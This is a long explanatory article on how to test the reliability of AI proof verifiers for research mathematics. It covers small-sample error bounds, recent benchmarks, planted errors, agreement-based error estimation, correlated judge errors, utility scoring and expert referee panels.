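The step-level method failed to verify three valid proofs, and in each case it stopped at an assumption that experts in the field don't bother to state.

Question 7 of First Proof concerns a discrete subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group. Mathematicians who work on this topic take such groups to be linear, meaning that their elements can be written faithfully as matrices, but the general definition doesn't require this. For example, the double cover of the group of real 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 is semisimple but not linear. Aletheia's valid proof, 7B, assumed linearity without stating it. The verifier found that the definition didn't guarantee linearity and did not add the assumption, so it could not complete the proof.

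When Sun supplied the linearity assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the verifier accepted 7B, after raising and withdrawing two false alarms. It raised one of them because it had found a series expansion online in a different form and mistook the difference for an error. The acceptance supports the diagnosis, but open problems have no known reference solution to supply.

The other two rejected proofs were for Question 10. Both invert the diagonal entries of a matrix that the question describes as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, but experts assume that the ones used in practice don't.

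It is debatable whether these verdicts were wrong. A proof that relies on an extra assumption does not prove the statement as written, and Lean would have rejected it too. But the experts were judging the question they had in mind. For an open problem, the most useful verdict might be a conditional one, such as "correct if the group is linear", which a specialist could settle quickly. Sun similarly suggests that the system ask a human expert when it meets this kind of ambiguity.

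### What a sample of ten can support

A verifier that accepts none of ten flawed proofs in a test could still accept up to about 26% of flawed proofs in general, at 95% confidence. This limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), from the same calculation used earlier for an audit of 60 rejected proofs. For larger samples with no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of proofs.

| Flawed proofs tested, none accepted | Highest plausible false acceptance rate |
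|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The 26% limit counts the three runs on ten proofs as ten trials because the step-level method's verdict on each proof was the same in all three runs, so the extra runs added almost no information about how it would do on other proofs. Counting them as 30 trials would lower the limit to 10%.

The sample is also too small to show that the step-level method catches errors better than ordinary prompting. It caught about two invalid proofs that a single prompt missed. If the two methods were equally good, then whenever only one of them caught an invalid proof, it would be the step-level method half of the time, so it would be the step-level method both times with a probability of one in four.

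The limits on recall are similarly wide. A verifier that accepts only 44% of valid proofs would still accept at least 8 out of 11 about one time in 20. Even if recall is exactly 8 out of 11 and 20% of the proofs being checked are valid, the uncertainty about false acceptances leaves precision uncertain. It would be 100% if the verifier never accepted a flawed proof, but only 41% if it accepted 26% of them.

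These calculations assume that the ten invalid proofs are a random sample of flawed proofs, but Sun mostly chose cases in which experts had described an unambiguous breakdown. The true rate for subtler errors could therefore be above 26%.

### Theorems and lemmas from new papers

Recent papers supply more research-level problems than unpublished results do. A model can't have learned a proof that appeared after its training ended, unless it can look the paper up.

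*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 398 proof problems made from theorems in 138 theoretical computer science papers. Its verifier first compares the results that a candidate proof cites with the original sources. Three separate runs of GPT-5.5 then vote on the proof, which passes if at least two approve. One author read ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct.

The same arithmetic applies here, but it bounds precision, because all ten proofs had already passed the verifier. With 95% confidence, at most 26% of accepted proofs of this kind are flawed, so precision is at least 74%. That is good evidence for a small amount of work, but it doesn't measure recall, because Yang and colleagues report no check of rejected proofs.

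The ten proofs also came from the part of the collection that is easier to trust. An automatic pipeline wrote all 398 problem statements, and the author reviewed only proofs of the 61 that the team had checked by hand. If the pipeline misstated some of the others, a proof could be valid and still not prove the theorem in the paper.

Familiarity with the papers doesn't seem to have mattered much. Yang and colleagues compared problems from before and after each model's assumed training cut-off. Seven of ten model configurations had a higher proportion of proofs accepted on the newer papers, and the differences ranged from −4.0 to +4.3 percentage points.

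*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) collects lemmas from papers posted within a single week and adds the definitions needed to understand them. A language model then judges candidate proofs without seeing the paper's own proof. In September 2025, expert mathematicians read 44 proofs that models had accepted when judging their own work. The experts confirmed 83% of the proofs accepted by GPT-5, 80% of those accepted by DeepSeek-R1 and 67% of those accepted by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

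The researchers conclude that language models are reliable judges, which seems too strong because between a sixth and a third of the accepted proofs were wrong. Each rate is based on only 10 to 20 proofs, too few to rank the three judges reliably. For example, if experts confirm 10 of 15 proofs, true precision could be as low as 42%.

No experts had checked the two batches from 2026 when the paper appeared. Peyronnet and colleagues expect newer judges to be at least as precise as the old ones, but the newer judges often disagree with each other. For 120 lemmas from April 2026, GPT-5.5 accepted 49 of its own proofs and Gemini 3.1 accepted 79 of the same proofs. The two judges therefore disagreed on at least 30 proofs, and one of them must be wrong about each.

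They also tried a step-by-step judge, which rejects a proof if any step contains an error. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and judge, 25 proofs passed instead of 49. Some of the additional rejections may be justified, but the researchers describe one that isn't. GPT-5 rejected a correct proof about maps between dynamical systems because one step contained a false passing remark. According to GPT-5's own critique, the main argument was correct and nothing later used the remark. Sun's confirmation stage is meant to prevent such rejections by counting only objections that threaten the proof.

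Extracted lemmas can also be missing assumptions. When GPT-5 extracted a lemma and judged its statement complete, experts agreed in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a prover might reasonably rely on a convention from the paper that the judge isn't given, much as 7B relied on linearity.

### Advanced proofs with known flaws

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses older mathematics but many more proofs. It collects 888 AI-written proofs for problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. Experts with PhD-level training marked each proof and distinguished fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix.

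The first two columns below are based only on the verdict. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also matched the experts' account of the error.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh setting) | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% |
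| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

GPT-5.5 therefore accepted about 27% of the flawed proofs. These figures imply that the set contains roughly 420 flawed proofs, so the margin of error is about four percentage points. The 27% is an estimate of how often a strong model misses errors when it reads a proof once, whereas the 26% from ten proofs was an upper limit.

GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete reason for about a quarter of its correct rejections. This hardly affects the score on a problem with a known answer, but on an open problem, a mathematician reading the critique might see that the objection was mistaken and could then reinstate a proof that is flawed for some other reason.

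These proofs were harder to judge than average because Kong and colleagues kept only those on which a smaller model's verdicts varied. The error rates therefore probably exaggerate how badly models do on AI-written proofs in general. They may be more accurate for open problems, where flawed proofs have usually passed a filter too.

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. For example, it treated conventional omissions or choices of notation as real errors.

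Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier on expert annotations and required eight separate passes to approve a proof. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it rejected 85% of the flawed proofs and accepted 79% of the valid ones, compared with 77% and 81% for a single pass. Using eight passes is a clear improvement, but accepting 15% of flawed proofs is still far too many for famous open problems, where almost every candidate is wrong. Kong and colleagues claim only that the verifier works on new proofs, which is weaker than claiming that it works on new problems.

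In a comparison of 11 models on 31 of the harder problems, models that wrote more correct proofs were also better at rejecting flawed ones (rank correlation 0.78). This is another reason for caution, and it fits Son and colleagues' finding that judges do worse on problems the underlying model usually fails to solve.

### Planted errors

Expert marking is expensive, so some researchers make flawed proofs themselves by taking a valid proof and making one step false. Since they know where the error is, they can check whether a verifier finds it. The original proof serves as a control, since a verifier that rejects both versions has not distinguished the flawed proof from the valid one.

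*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) applies this method to real proofs. A language model rewrites one line so that it is wrong but still sensible, for example by changing "closed interval" to "open interval" or "irrational" to "rational". The tested models were much worse at detecting the change in longer proofs. This is discouraging for research mathematics, where a proof can fill a hundred pages or more.

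The paper warns that its data may be noisy, which could happen if a planted error leaves a statement true. For example, every continuous function on a closed interval is bounded, but a continuous function on an open interval can be unbounded, as 1/*x* is between 0 and 1. Changing "closed" to "open" therefore breaks a proof that relies on the general theorem. But if the function is a polynomial, the altered sentence is still true, and a verifier is right to accept it.

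*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) uses a wider range of errors in a set of 77 olympiad proofs: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications. The researchers planted logical gaps most often because these are easier to control and to spot. That makes the labels more reliable but may also make the test easier. The other six proofs have no planted errors, but six are too few to measure how often a verifier rejects valid proofs. A verifier that accepted all six might still reject up to 39% of valid proofs.

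*FormalRewardBench* (2026) plants errors in formal proofs and tries to make them deceptive. One strategy adds comments that defend the faulty reasoning. Another pads the proof with intermediate lemmas and sophisticated techniques. A third asks a language model to make a mistake that language models commonly make.

A tester can also change the statement so that it is false and ask an AI system to prove it. Any proof the system produces must contain an error, so nobody has to grade it, and the error is the system's own. Yang and colleagues adapted part of their verifier's instructions from BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark built on false statements. However, a verifier can reject such a proof by finding a counterexample to the statement, without locating the faulty step. This is less likely to work on an open problem, where nobody knows whether the statement is true.

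### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

A good score on planted errors means little if AI systems make different errors when left alone. The figures from Kong and colleagues partly support this objection. Among 94 failed proofs by GPT-5.5, 44% had a strategic error, such as misreading the problem or aiming at the wrong goal. Changing one line of a valid proof can't produce an error like that. For a weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the share was 27%, so planted errors may become less realistic as provers improve. (An automatic verifier identified the failures, so these shares are approximate.)

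But when GPT-5.5 acted as the verifier, only 10% of the flawed proofs it accepted had strategic errors, while 66% had errors of reasoning, such as false claims and unjustified leaps. Researchers can plant errors of reasoning, so the method covers many of the errors that verifiers miss.

A natural error usually fits the proof around it, and this difference from planted errors is the harder one to remove. First Proof's Question 1 is about the relationship between two probability measures from quantum field theory. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe an AI-written answer to this question that introduced a false claim as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and then reasoned correctly from that claim. When an error is planted, later lines often still depend on the original version of the changed step, so a verifier can notice the mismatch without understanding the mathematics.

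The same authors built a detector for unsupported claims and tried it on eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model. The detector searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and then a language model decides whether the claim lacks support. The authors judged that all eight proofs relied on an unsupported claim, and the detector caught four. The other four had no such phrase near the error. Several used a real theorem or a standard result in a setting where it doesn't apply. Eight proofs are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that an obvious planted gap could be much easier to find than a natural one.

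A direct test would give the same verifier planted and natural errors in proofs of similar length and difficulty. Natural errors with reliable labels are scarce, though withdrawn papers are one possible source. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses real errors identified by expert referees. A language model gives the verifier credit only for finding the specific defect, such as a missing condition or a false statement, and not for a vague complaint about the right paragraph.

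Unlike a marked test set, planted errors can be used to test a verifier on a proof whose correctness nobody knows. If a verifier accepts a long candidate proof of an open problem, a tester could make 20 copies, break a different essential step in each, and submit them all. If the verifier accepts 8 of the copies, its approval of the original is very weak evidence that the proof is correct. If it rejects all 20, it probably misses no more than about 14% of such changes in that proof. It could still have missed a false lemma in the original on which the whole argument depends.

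## Tests that use no answer at all: agreement between verifiers and usefulness of the proof

Researchers can test a verifier even when they haven't planted an error in a candidate proof and don't know whether it is correct. They can compare the verifier's verdicts with those of other verifiers, or check whether a proof helps a model solve related problems. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing answer, so its result is only as reliable as that assumption.

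### Estimating error rates from agreement

Accurate verifiers must agree with each other most of the time, so how often verifiers agree is evidence about how accurate they are. Statisticians first used this idea in medicine, where a patient's true condition may be unknown. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing that condition.

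Suppose verifiers A, B and C judge the same large pile of candidate proofs. To keep the algebra short, assume that each verifier is right equally often on correct and flawed proofs. Write *a* for that accuracy. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

$$P(\text{A and B agree}) = a_A a_B + (1-a_A)(1-a_B)$$

Now let *c* = 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for a verifier that flips a coin and 1 for a perfect one. The equation becomes 2*P* − 1 = *c*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub>. The three pairs of verifiers give three such products, and these determine each accuracy. For example,

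$$c_A^2 = \frac{(c_A c_B)(c_A c_C)}{c_B c_C}$$

If A and B agree on 68% of the proofs, and C agrees with each of them on 62%, the products *c*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub>, *c*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>C</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>*c*<sub>C</sub> are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24. Then *c*<sub>A</sub> is 0.6, so A is right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

Verifiers are seldom equally accurate on valid and flawed proofs. In the test by Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of valid proofs but rejected only 38% of flawed ones. The full model therefore has two unknowns for each verifier, its recall and its false acceptance rate, plus the base rate. With three verifiers, that makes seven unknowns. Their verdicts on a proof can form eight patterns whose frequencies add up to 100%, so the data supply exactly seven independent numbers.

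Dawid and Skene solved for the unknowns with the EM algorithm, which starts from a guess, such as the majority verdict on each proof, and then alternates between two steps described in the documentation of Toloka's data-labelling software. One step uses the current error rates to calculate how likely each proof is to be correct. The other uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. The algorithm stops when the estimates barely change.

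Two verifiers are enough if they judge two pools of proofs with different base rates. A single pool gives three independent frequencies for five unknowns. A second pool adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its own base rate, so there are six of each. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, introduced this version and applied it to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine. The pools were 555 people from a school district and 1,322 people from a sanatorium.

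They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In an earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively. The estimates were close, but the problem was easy because both tests were very accurate and the estimated share of people with the disease differed widely between the two pools (3% and 72%).

According to *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), the method assumes that the pools have different base rates, that each test has the same error rates in both pools, and that the tests err independently given the truth. Equal error rates are doubtful for proof verifiers. Language models judge worse on problems they can't solve, so their error rates would probably differ between a pool of olympiad proofs and a pool of proofs of open problems. Error rates may differ even between two AI systems' proofs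 of the same problems. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a judge's error rates can depend on the material it reads and don't in general carry over from one system to another.

The equations also have a second solution, in which correct and flawed proofs are swapped and every verifier is worse than chance. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the established test has some practical value. That assumption is safe for a tuberculosis test but less safe for a proof verifier. When Son and colleagues had several AI evaluators rank solutions to research-level problems, AceMath-72B-RM, a reward model specialised in mathematics, ranked the wrong solution above the correct one in about four out of five comparisons.

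### What shared errors do to the estimates

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. It requires that when A overlooks the flaw in a proof, B is no more likely than usual to overlook it. But language models learn from similar text, and some flaws are hard for any verifier to catch.

In the table below, A and B still have a true accuracy of 80% and C of 70%. Only the overlap between A's and B's errors changes.

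| Errors of A and B | A and B agree | Estimated accuracy of A and B | Estimated accuracy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 80% | 70% |
| Mostly shared | 90% | 95% | 63% |
| Identical | 100% | 100% | 62% |

Errors shared by A and B make both look more accurate than they are and make C look less accurate, although C is the only verifier whose verdicts are independent. If A and B are copies of one program, they never disagree, so the method estimates an error rate of zero for both. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) examines how dependent errors affect such estimates in medicine.

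The inflated accuracies are most misleading for a proof that all three verifiers accept. If 1 candidate in 100 is correct, the accuracies in the middle row imply that such a proof has an 85% chance of being correct, but the real chance is about 11%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this overlap among language models that chose the better of two responses. These weren't proofs, so the exact figures may not transfer. The researchers had trusted labels for a set of examples, so they could calculate the correlation ρ between two judges' errors directly. They then converted its average into an effective number of independent judges:

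$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

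Using judges from different companies hardly helped. On the same data, the average error correlation was 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Adding the five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of this mixed group was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own.

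Repeated runs of one model can all make the same error. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* describes a proof with a human grade of 1 out of 7. With a prompt that included a marking scheme, GPT-5 mini gave it 7 points in all 16 gradings. With another prompt, the model's average grade for the proof was 2.9. In one of those gradings, it objected that the proof asserted an inequality without a clear derivation, whereas with the marking scheme it had called the same inequality "clear and valid". Sun saw similar repeated errors in the First Proof test, where the simpler methods accepted the same flawed proofs run after run.

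A measure of disagreement can't detect when a panel of verifiers is unanimously wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) discusses one such measure, vote entropy, which is highest when the panel splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous, whether right or wrong.

If a tester treats the best verifier as the truth, every disagreement counts as the other verifier's error. Walter and Irwig compare this with assuming that a senior doctor never misdiagnoses anyone, and warn that it biases the error rates estimated for the others. It is better to examine the disagreements, as *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) does for the 17 solutions on which its own verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed. GPT-5.4 was right about 13 of them and the paper's verifier about 4. In 10 of the 13, the paper's verifier had passed a solution that omitted an important step.

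Reading the proofs on which two verifiers disagree is an efficient way to find verifier errors, because one of the two verdicts must be wrong each time. But it misses flawed proofs that both verifiers accepted, and these may be common when the prover and the verifiers are similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

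Statisticians can build the overlap into the model, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does. A small set of trusted labels would also help. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that using such a set to calibrate the whole panel usually works better than using it to keep only the most accurate judges. For open problems, those labels have to come from solved problems, which brings back the assumption of equal error rates.

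Verifiers that work differently are probably a better choice. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence between tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The closest equivalent for proofs is to combine a prose verifier with formalization.

### Rejecting a proof if any check objects

Shared errors also limit what a user gains by running one verifier several times. Suppose each run catches a flaw with probability 0.6. The probability that at least one of three independent runs catches it is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. If the three runs always give the same result, the probability stays at 60%.

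Real runs fall in between because some flaws are easier to see. If each run catches half of all flaws with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, the average is still 60%, but three runs together catch about 83%. A majority vote would be a bad way to combine them because it catches a flaw from the harder half only 22% of the time, compared with 30% for a single run.

Pessimistic verification instead rejects a proof if any run reports an error. The plain version repeats the same check of the whole proof, while the progressive version also checks halves and quarters and stops as soon as it finds an error.

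The results that Huang and colleagues obtained with GPT-5-mini allow a rough estimate of how much the checks overlap. A single check caught about 66% of flawed proofs and rejected 8% of correct ones. Three progressive rounds make up to seven checks. If these erred independently at the same rates, together they would catch 99.9% of flawed proofs, and recall would fall to 56%. The actual figures were 82% and 85%, so the checks must mostly miss the same flaws and object to the same correct proofs. (The calculation is crude because six of the seven checks concentrate on only part of the proof, and may behave differently from a check of the whole.)

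The progressive version also uses much less compute than repetition. The scores below are a balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected.

| Method, with GPT-5-mini | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.78 | $0.006 |
| Up to seven progressive checks | 0.85 | $0.014 |
| Twelve checks of the whole proof | 0.87 | $0.071 |

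Catching more flaws matters most when correct proofs are rare, but the progressive version still doesn't catch enough. If 1 candidate in 100 is correct, GPT-5-mini's measured error rates imply a precision of about 2.7% with a single check and 4.5% with the progressive version.

Huang and colleagues argue that false rejections are a minor drawback, since a model usually has to explain an error before it can report one. Their manual review supports this for strong models: 8 of 10 "false" rejections by Gemini 3 Pro and 10 of 20 by GPT-5-mini identified a critical error that the human markers had overlooked. The small model Qwen3-30B-A3B raised mostly nonsensical objections. Weak models gained more from pessimistic verification but also rejected more correct proofs.

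If a single objection is enough to reject a proof, longer proofs are more likely to be wrongly rejected. For example, if a verifier divides a correct research proof into 200 pieces and has an independent 1% chance of raising an unfounded objection to each, it will reject the proof 87% of the time. The objection may be to an unstated convention, as it was for valid proofs rejected in Sun's test. For a long proof, it makes more sense to send each objection to a mathematician than to let a single one decide the verdict. Settling a specific objection takes expert time, but much less than refereeing the whole proof.

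Passing every check is even weaker evidence if the prover has revised the proof until the objections stopped. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro attempt the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad this way. It scored 13 out of 42 without a verifier, 17 with twelve repeated checks and 22 with progressive checks. Even with progressive checks, only one of the six final proofs received full marks, and two received none.

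### Judging a proof by what it helps to solve

All the methods so far depend on a verifier finding fault with the text of a proof. Son and colleagues developed Consequence-Based Utility, which scores a candidate solution without asking a model to judge it. Instead, a model receives the problem and the candidate solution, then tries to answer related questions whose answers are known. The more it answers correctly, the higher the candidate scores.

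In symbols, let *Q* be the original problem, *C* the candidate solution and *N*(*Q*) the set of related questions. A model *M* reads *Q* and *C* and writes an answer *C̃* to a related question *Q*\*. The function *v* is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The utility of *C* is then

$$U(C)=\frac{1}{|N(Q)|}\sum_{Q^*\in N(Q)}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde C\sim M(\cdot\mid Q,C,Q^*)}\big[v(Q^*,\tilde C)\big]$$

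The expectation is the model's chance of success, which the researchers estimate by sampling many answers. If the model answers one of two related questions correctly in 24 of 32 attempts and the other in 16 of 32, the utility is 40/64, or 0.625.

One of their problems concerns the asymptotic Hecke algebra of type *D*<sub>8</sub>, which has one basis element *t<sub>w</sub>* for each element *w* of a certain finite group generated by reflections. The problem is to sum *t<sub>w</sub>* over a special set of group elements, the distinguished involutions, square the result, and add up the coefficients. The sum is the identity of the algebra, so squaring leaves it unchanged and the total is the number of distinguished involutions. That equals the number of left cells, which are certain subsets of the group, and *D*<sub>8</sub> has 11,504 of them.

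A flawed AI-written solution correctly sets out to count the left cells, but assumes there are as many of them as irreducible representations of the group, and answers 170. One of the related questions asks for the same total in type *E*<sub>7</sub>. A model that follows the correct solution will count the left cells of *E*<sub>7</sub>, while one that follows the flawed solution will probably count representations and get the answer wrong.

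Son and colleagues tested the method on 70 original problems written by university mathematicians, who also wrote 122 variants as related questions. Each original problem came with nine AI-written solutions, four correct and five incorrect, and one written by the problem's author. The researchers compared two ways of scoring solutions with the same model. As a judge, the model scored each solution 64 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. For the utility score, it made 64 attempts at related questions.

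One measure is how often the solution with the highest score is correct. Another is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one for the same problem, with a tie counting as half. For example, four correct and five incorrect solutions form 20 pairs. If the correct solution scores higher in 15 pairs and ties in 2, the AUC is 16/20, or 80%. Random scores would give 50%.

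| Model | Top choice correct, as judge | Top choice correct, by utility | AUC, as judge | AUC, by utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |

Utility beat judging on both measures for all four models, though by very different margins. Its advantage was larger for human-written solutions. As a judge, GPT-OSS-120B scored the author's own solution better than the average incorrect one for only 49% of problems, while utility did so for 83%. Mathematicians often write tersely, and judges seem to score terse solutions worse. Utility's advantage on human-written solutions is encouraging for research mathematics, where a correct proof may not look like a model answer.

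Of 112 incorrect solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above average as a judge but below average by utility, about 71% skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, and 69% contained plainly incorrect reasoning. A solution with a missing step gives a model little to reuse on the next question, even if it looks convincing.

Utility works worse on easy problems because the model can solve the related questions whichever solution it has read. On contest-level problems, GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was correct 93.5% of the time when it chose as a judge and 85.6% when it chose by utility. The method also can't tell good solutions from bad ones if the related questions are so hard that the model fails all of them.

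### From usefulness to correctness

Son and colleagues motivate their method with the Riemann Hypothesis, which many theorems in number theory assume. Those theorems lend support to the hypothesis, but they are not evidence that any particular attempt to prove it is correct, which is what a proof verifier has to judge.

A flawed proof can also contain a good method. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Percy Heawood found the error in 1890, and in the same paper he used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough. A model given Kempe's paper would presumably do better on related colouring problems, so the flawed proof would have high utility.

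The Hecke algebra example has the same weakness. The flawed solution contains the key idea, that the sum is the identity, and the mistake comes after it. A model that knew how to count left cells could take the idea, ignore the mistake and answer the *E*<sub>7</sub> question correctly. As models become more capable, they will repair more of the flawed proofs they read. Utility will then become less informative unless the related questions also become harder.

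A correct proof can have a low utility score, for instance if it checks thousands of cases by computer or relies on a coincidence in one particular dimension. A user who treated the score as a verdict on correctness would reject it.

For an open problem, someone must also find related questions with known answers that the candidate's method would help solve. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each package of a problem, its variants and their solutions. They told the problem writers to make variants that would become straightforward to anyone who understood the original, which requires knowing the solution. The team also tried questions from earlier papers and from Gemini 3 Pro, and utility still beat judging by a wide margin. But AI models supplied the labels in that experiment, so the researchers don't treat it as independent evidence that the method works.

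The expert-written problems all had checkable final answers, such as 11,504. Most of the incorrect solutions therefore probably ended in a wrong answer, which may have misled the model on the related questions. A flawed proof of a true theorem reaches the right conclusion through a bad step, so the AUC of 79.6%, measured on problems with computable answers, may overstate performance on such proofs. Son and colleagues leave open problems to future work.

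The test pools also always contained correct solutions. Utility only ranks candidates, so one will still come first even if all of them are flawed. The researchers turned scores into verdicts by fitting a cut-off with logistic regression. With GPT-OSS-120B, the verdicts were right 73.5% of the time using utility and 64.7% using the judge's score, in a pool where rejecting everything would have been right more than half of the time. This accuracy is far too low to justify accepting a proof of a famous conjecture.

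Utility might work better as a supplement to a judge, because the two fail for different reasons. The evidence is mixed. Combining both scores raised accuracy for Qwen3-235B-A22B to 79.7%, from 72.7% with utility alone. For the other three models, adding the judge's score raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Consistency checks

Researchers can also look for verdicts that can't all be right. The easiest check is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the prompt, and see whether the verdict changes. Son and colleagues scored their solutions with three judging prompts, and GPT-OSS-120B ranked the solutions almost identically each time, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.95. Yet its AUC as a judge was only 71.4%, so it must have repeated most of its mistakes across prompts. This check can therefore expose an unreliable verifier, but a verifier that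 passes may still be making the same mistakes each time.

A stronger check is to give the verifier a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation. At least one of them is flawed, so if the verifier accepts both, it has wrongly accepted at least one. The check is suitable for open problems because nobody needs to know whether the statement is true. If a verifier accepts both proofs for 12 out of 100 statements, at least 12 of those 24 accepted proofs are flawed.

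Passing this check means less, because a verifier that rejects everything will pass, and so will one that accepts any proof of a conjecture most mathematicians believe and rejects any disproof. The two proofs should therefore be about equally convincing, and experts should be divided on some of the statements.

Nobody seems to have published such a test of a prose verifier, although the material for one may already exist. Yang and colleagues built a system that tries both to prove and to disprove statements, and they instructed its verifier to reject any proof or disproof with an unresolved gap in an important step. Counting the statements for which the verifier accepted both would take little extra work.

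Researchers who use formal languages already work with both a statement and its negation. In *FaithformBench* (2026), an AI prover attempts to prove each formal statement and its negation, and the result is "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive". This tests whether the translation into Lean produced a false statement. A sound kernel should never accept proofs of both. *Maestro* (2026) describes a judge that confirms a claimed refutation only if there is a machine-checked proof of the exact negation or a machine-checked counterexample.

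Lean can accept a formal proof whose assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests for this by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and running the proof again. If Lean still accepts the proof, it did not depend on the original conclusion. The test was added after the formalization of an entry about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals from a reference work on mathematical functions. The formal statement had passed a check for faithfulness that translated it back into ordinary language, but two of its assumptions were incompatible.

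A tester could try the same thing on a prose verifier by keeping the candidate proof but changing the theorem, for example by strengthening a bound beyond what the argument could prove. If the verifier accepts the proof for both theorems, it probably isn't checking whether the argument proves the theorem.

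## Panels of expert referees

Comparing verdicts can expose an unreliable verifier, but when two verdicts conflict, someone still has to read the proof and decide which one is right. Researchers usually ask several mathematicians in the field to grade the same proof, then use a rule to combine the grades into one verdict. They treat that verdict as the truth and count the verifier's false acceptances and false rejections as they would on a problem with a known answer.

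The panel's mistakes distort the verifier's measured error rate. If a panel misjudges 5% of proofs, a perfect verifier will seem wrong on 5% of them, while a verifier that makes the same mistakes as the panel will seem perfect. Such a panel can't reliably show that a verifier's error rate is below 1%, however many proofs it reads.

The smallest panel is a single expert, as in *IMProofBench*, a private set of 39 research-level problems where each problem's author grades the AI-written proofs. Authors know their problems better than anyone, but a single grade doesn't show whether a second expert would agree.

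### How First Proof graded its second batch

For First Proof's first batch, in February 2026, anyone could post solutions, and mathematicians discussed them on a message board without formally grading them. This did not work very well. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check. Mathematicians also spotted possible holes in at least one of the six proofs that OpenAI had called likely correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

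For the second batch, in June, the organisers borrowed the way journals review papers. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians contributed ten new problems that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. One expert refereed each of these human proofs, and some of the authors then revised theirs. The authors also tried their problems on several commercial models, none of which solved any of the ten.
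2. The organisers ran four AI systems on the problems, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. One system produced nothing for Problem 6 because of a technical failure, which left 39 solutions.
3. The organisers recruited three referees for each problem, 30 in all, from names that the authors had suggested. They hid the systems' identities behind animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution two or three referees depending on how intricate it looked.
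4. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification, but had to reach their own judgments.
5. Each referee graded a solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or one to reject.
6. The editors read the reports and chose a single verdict for each solution.

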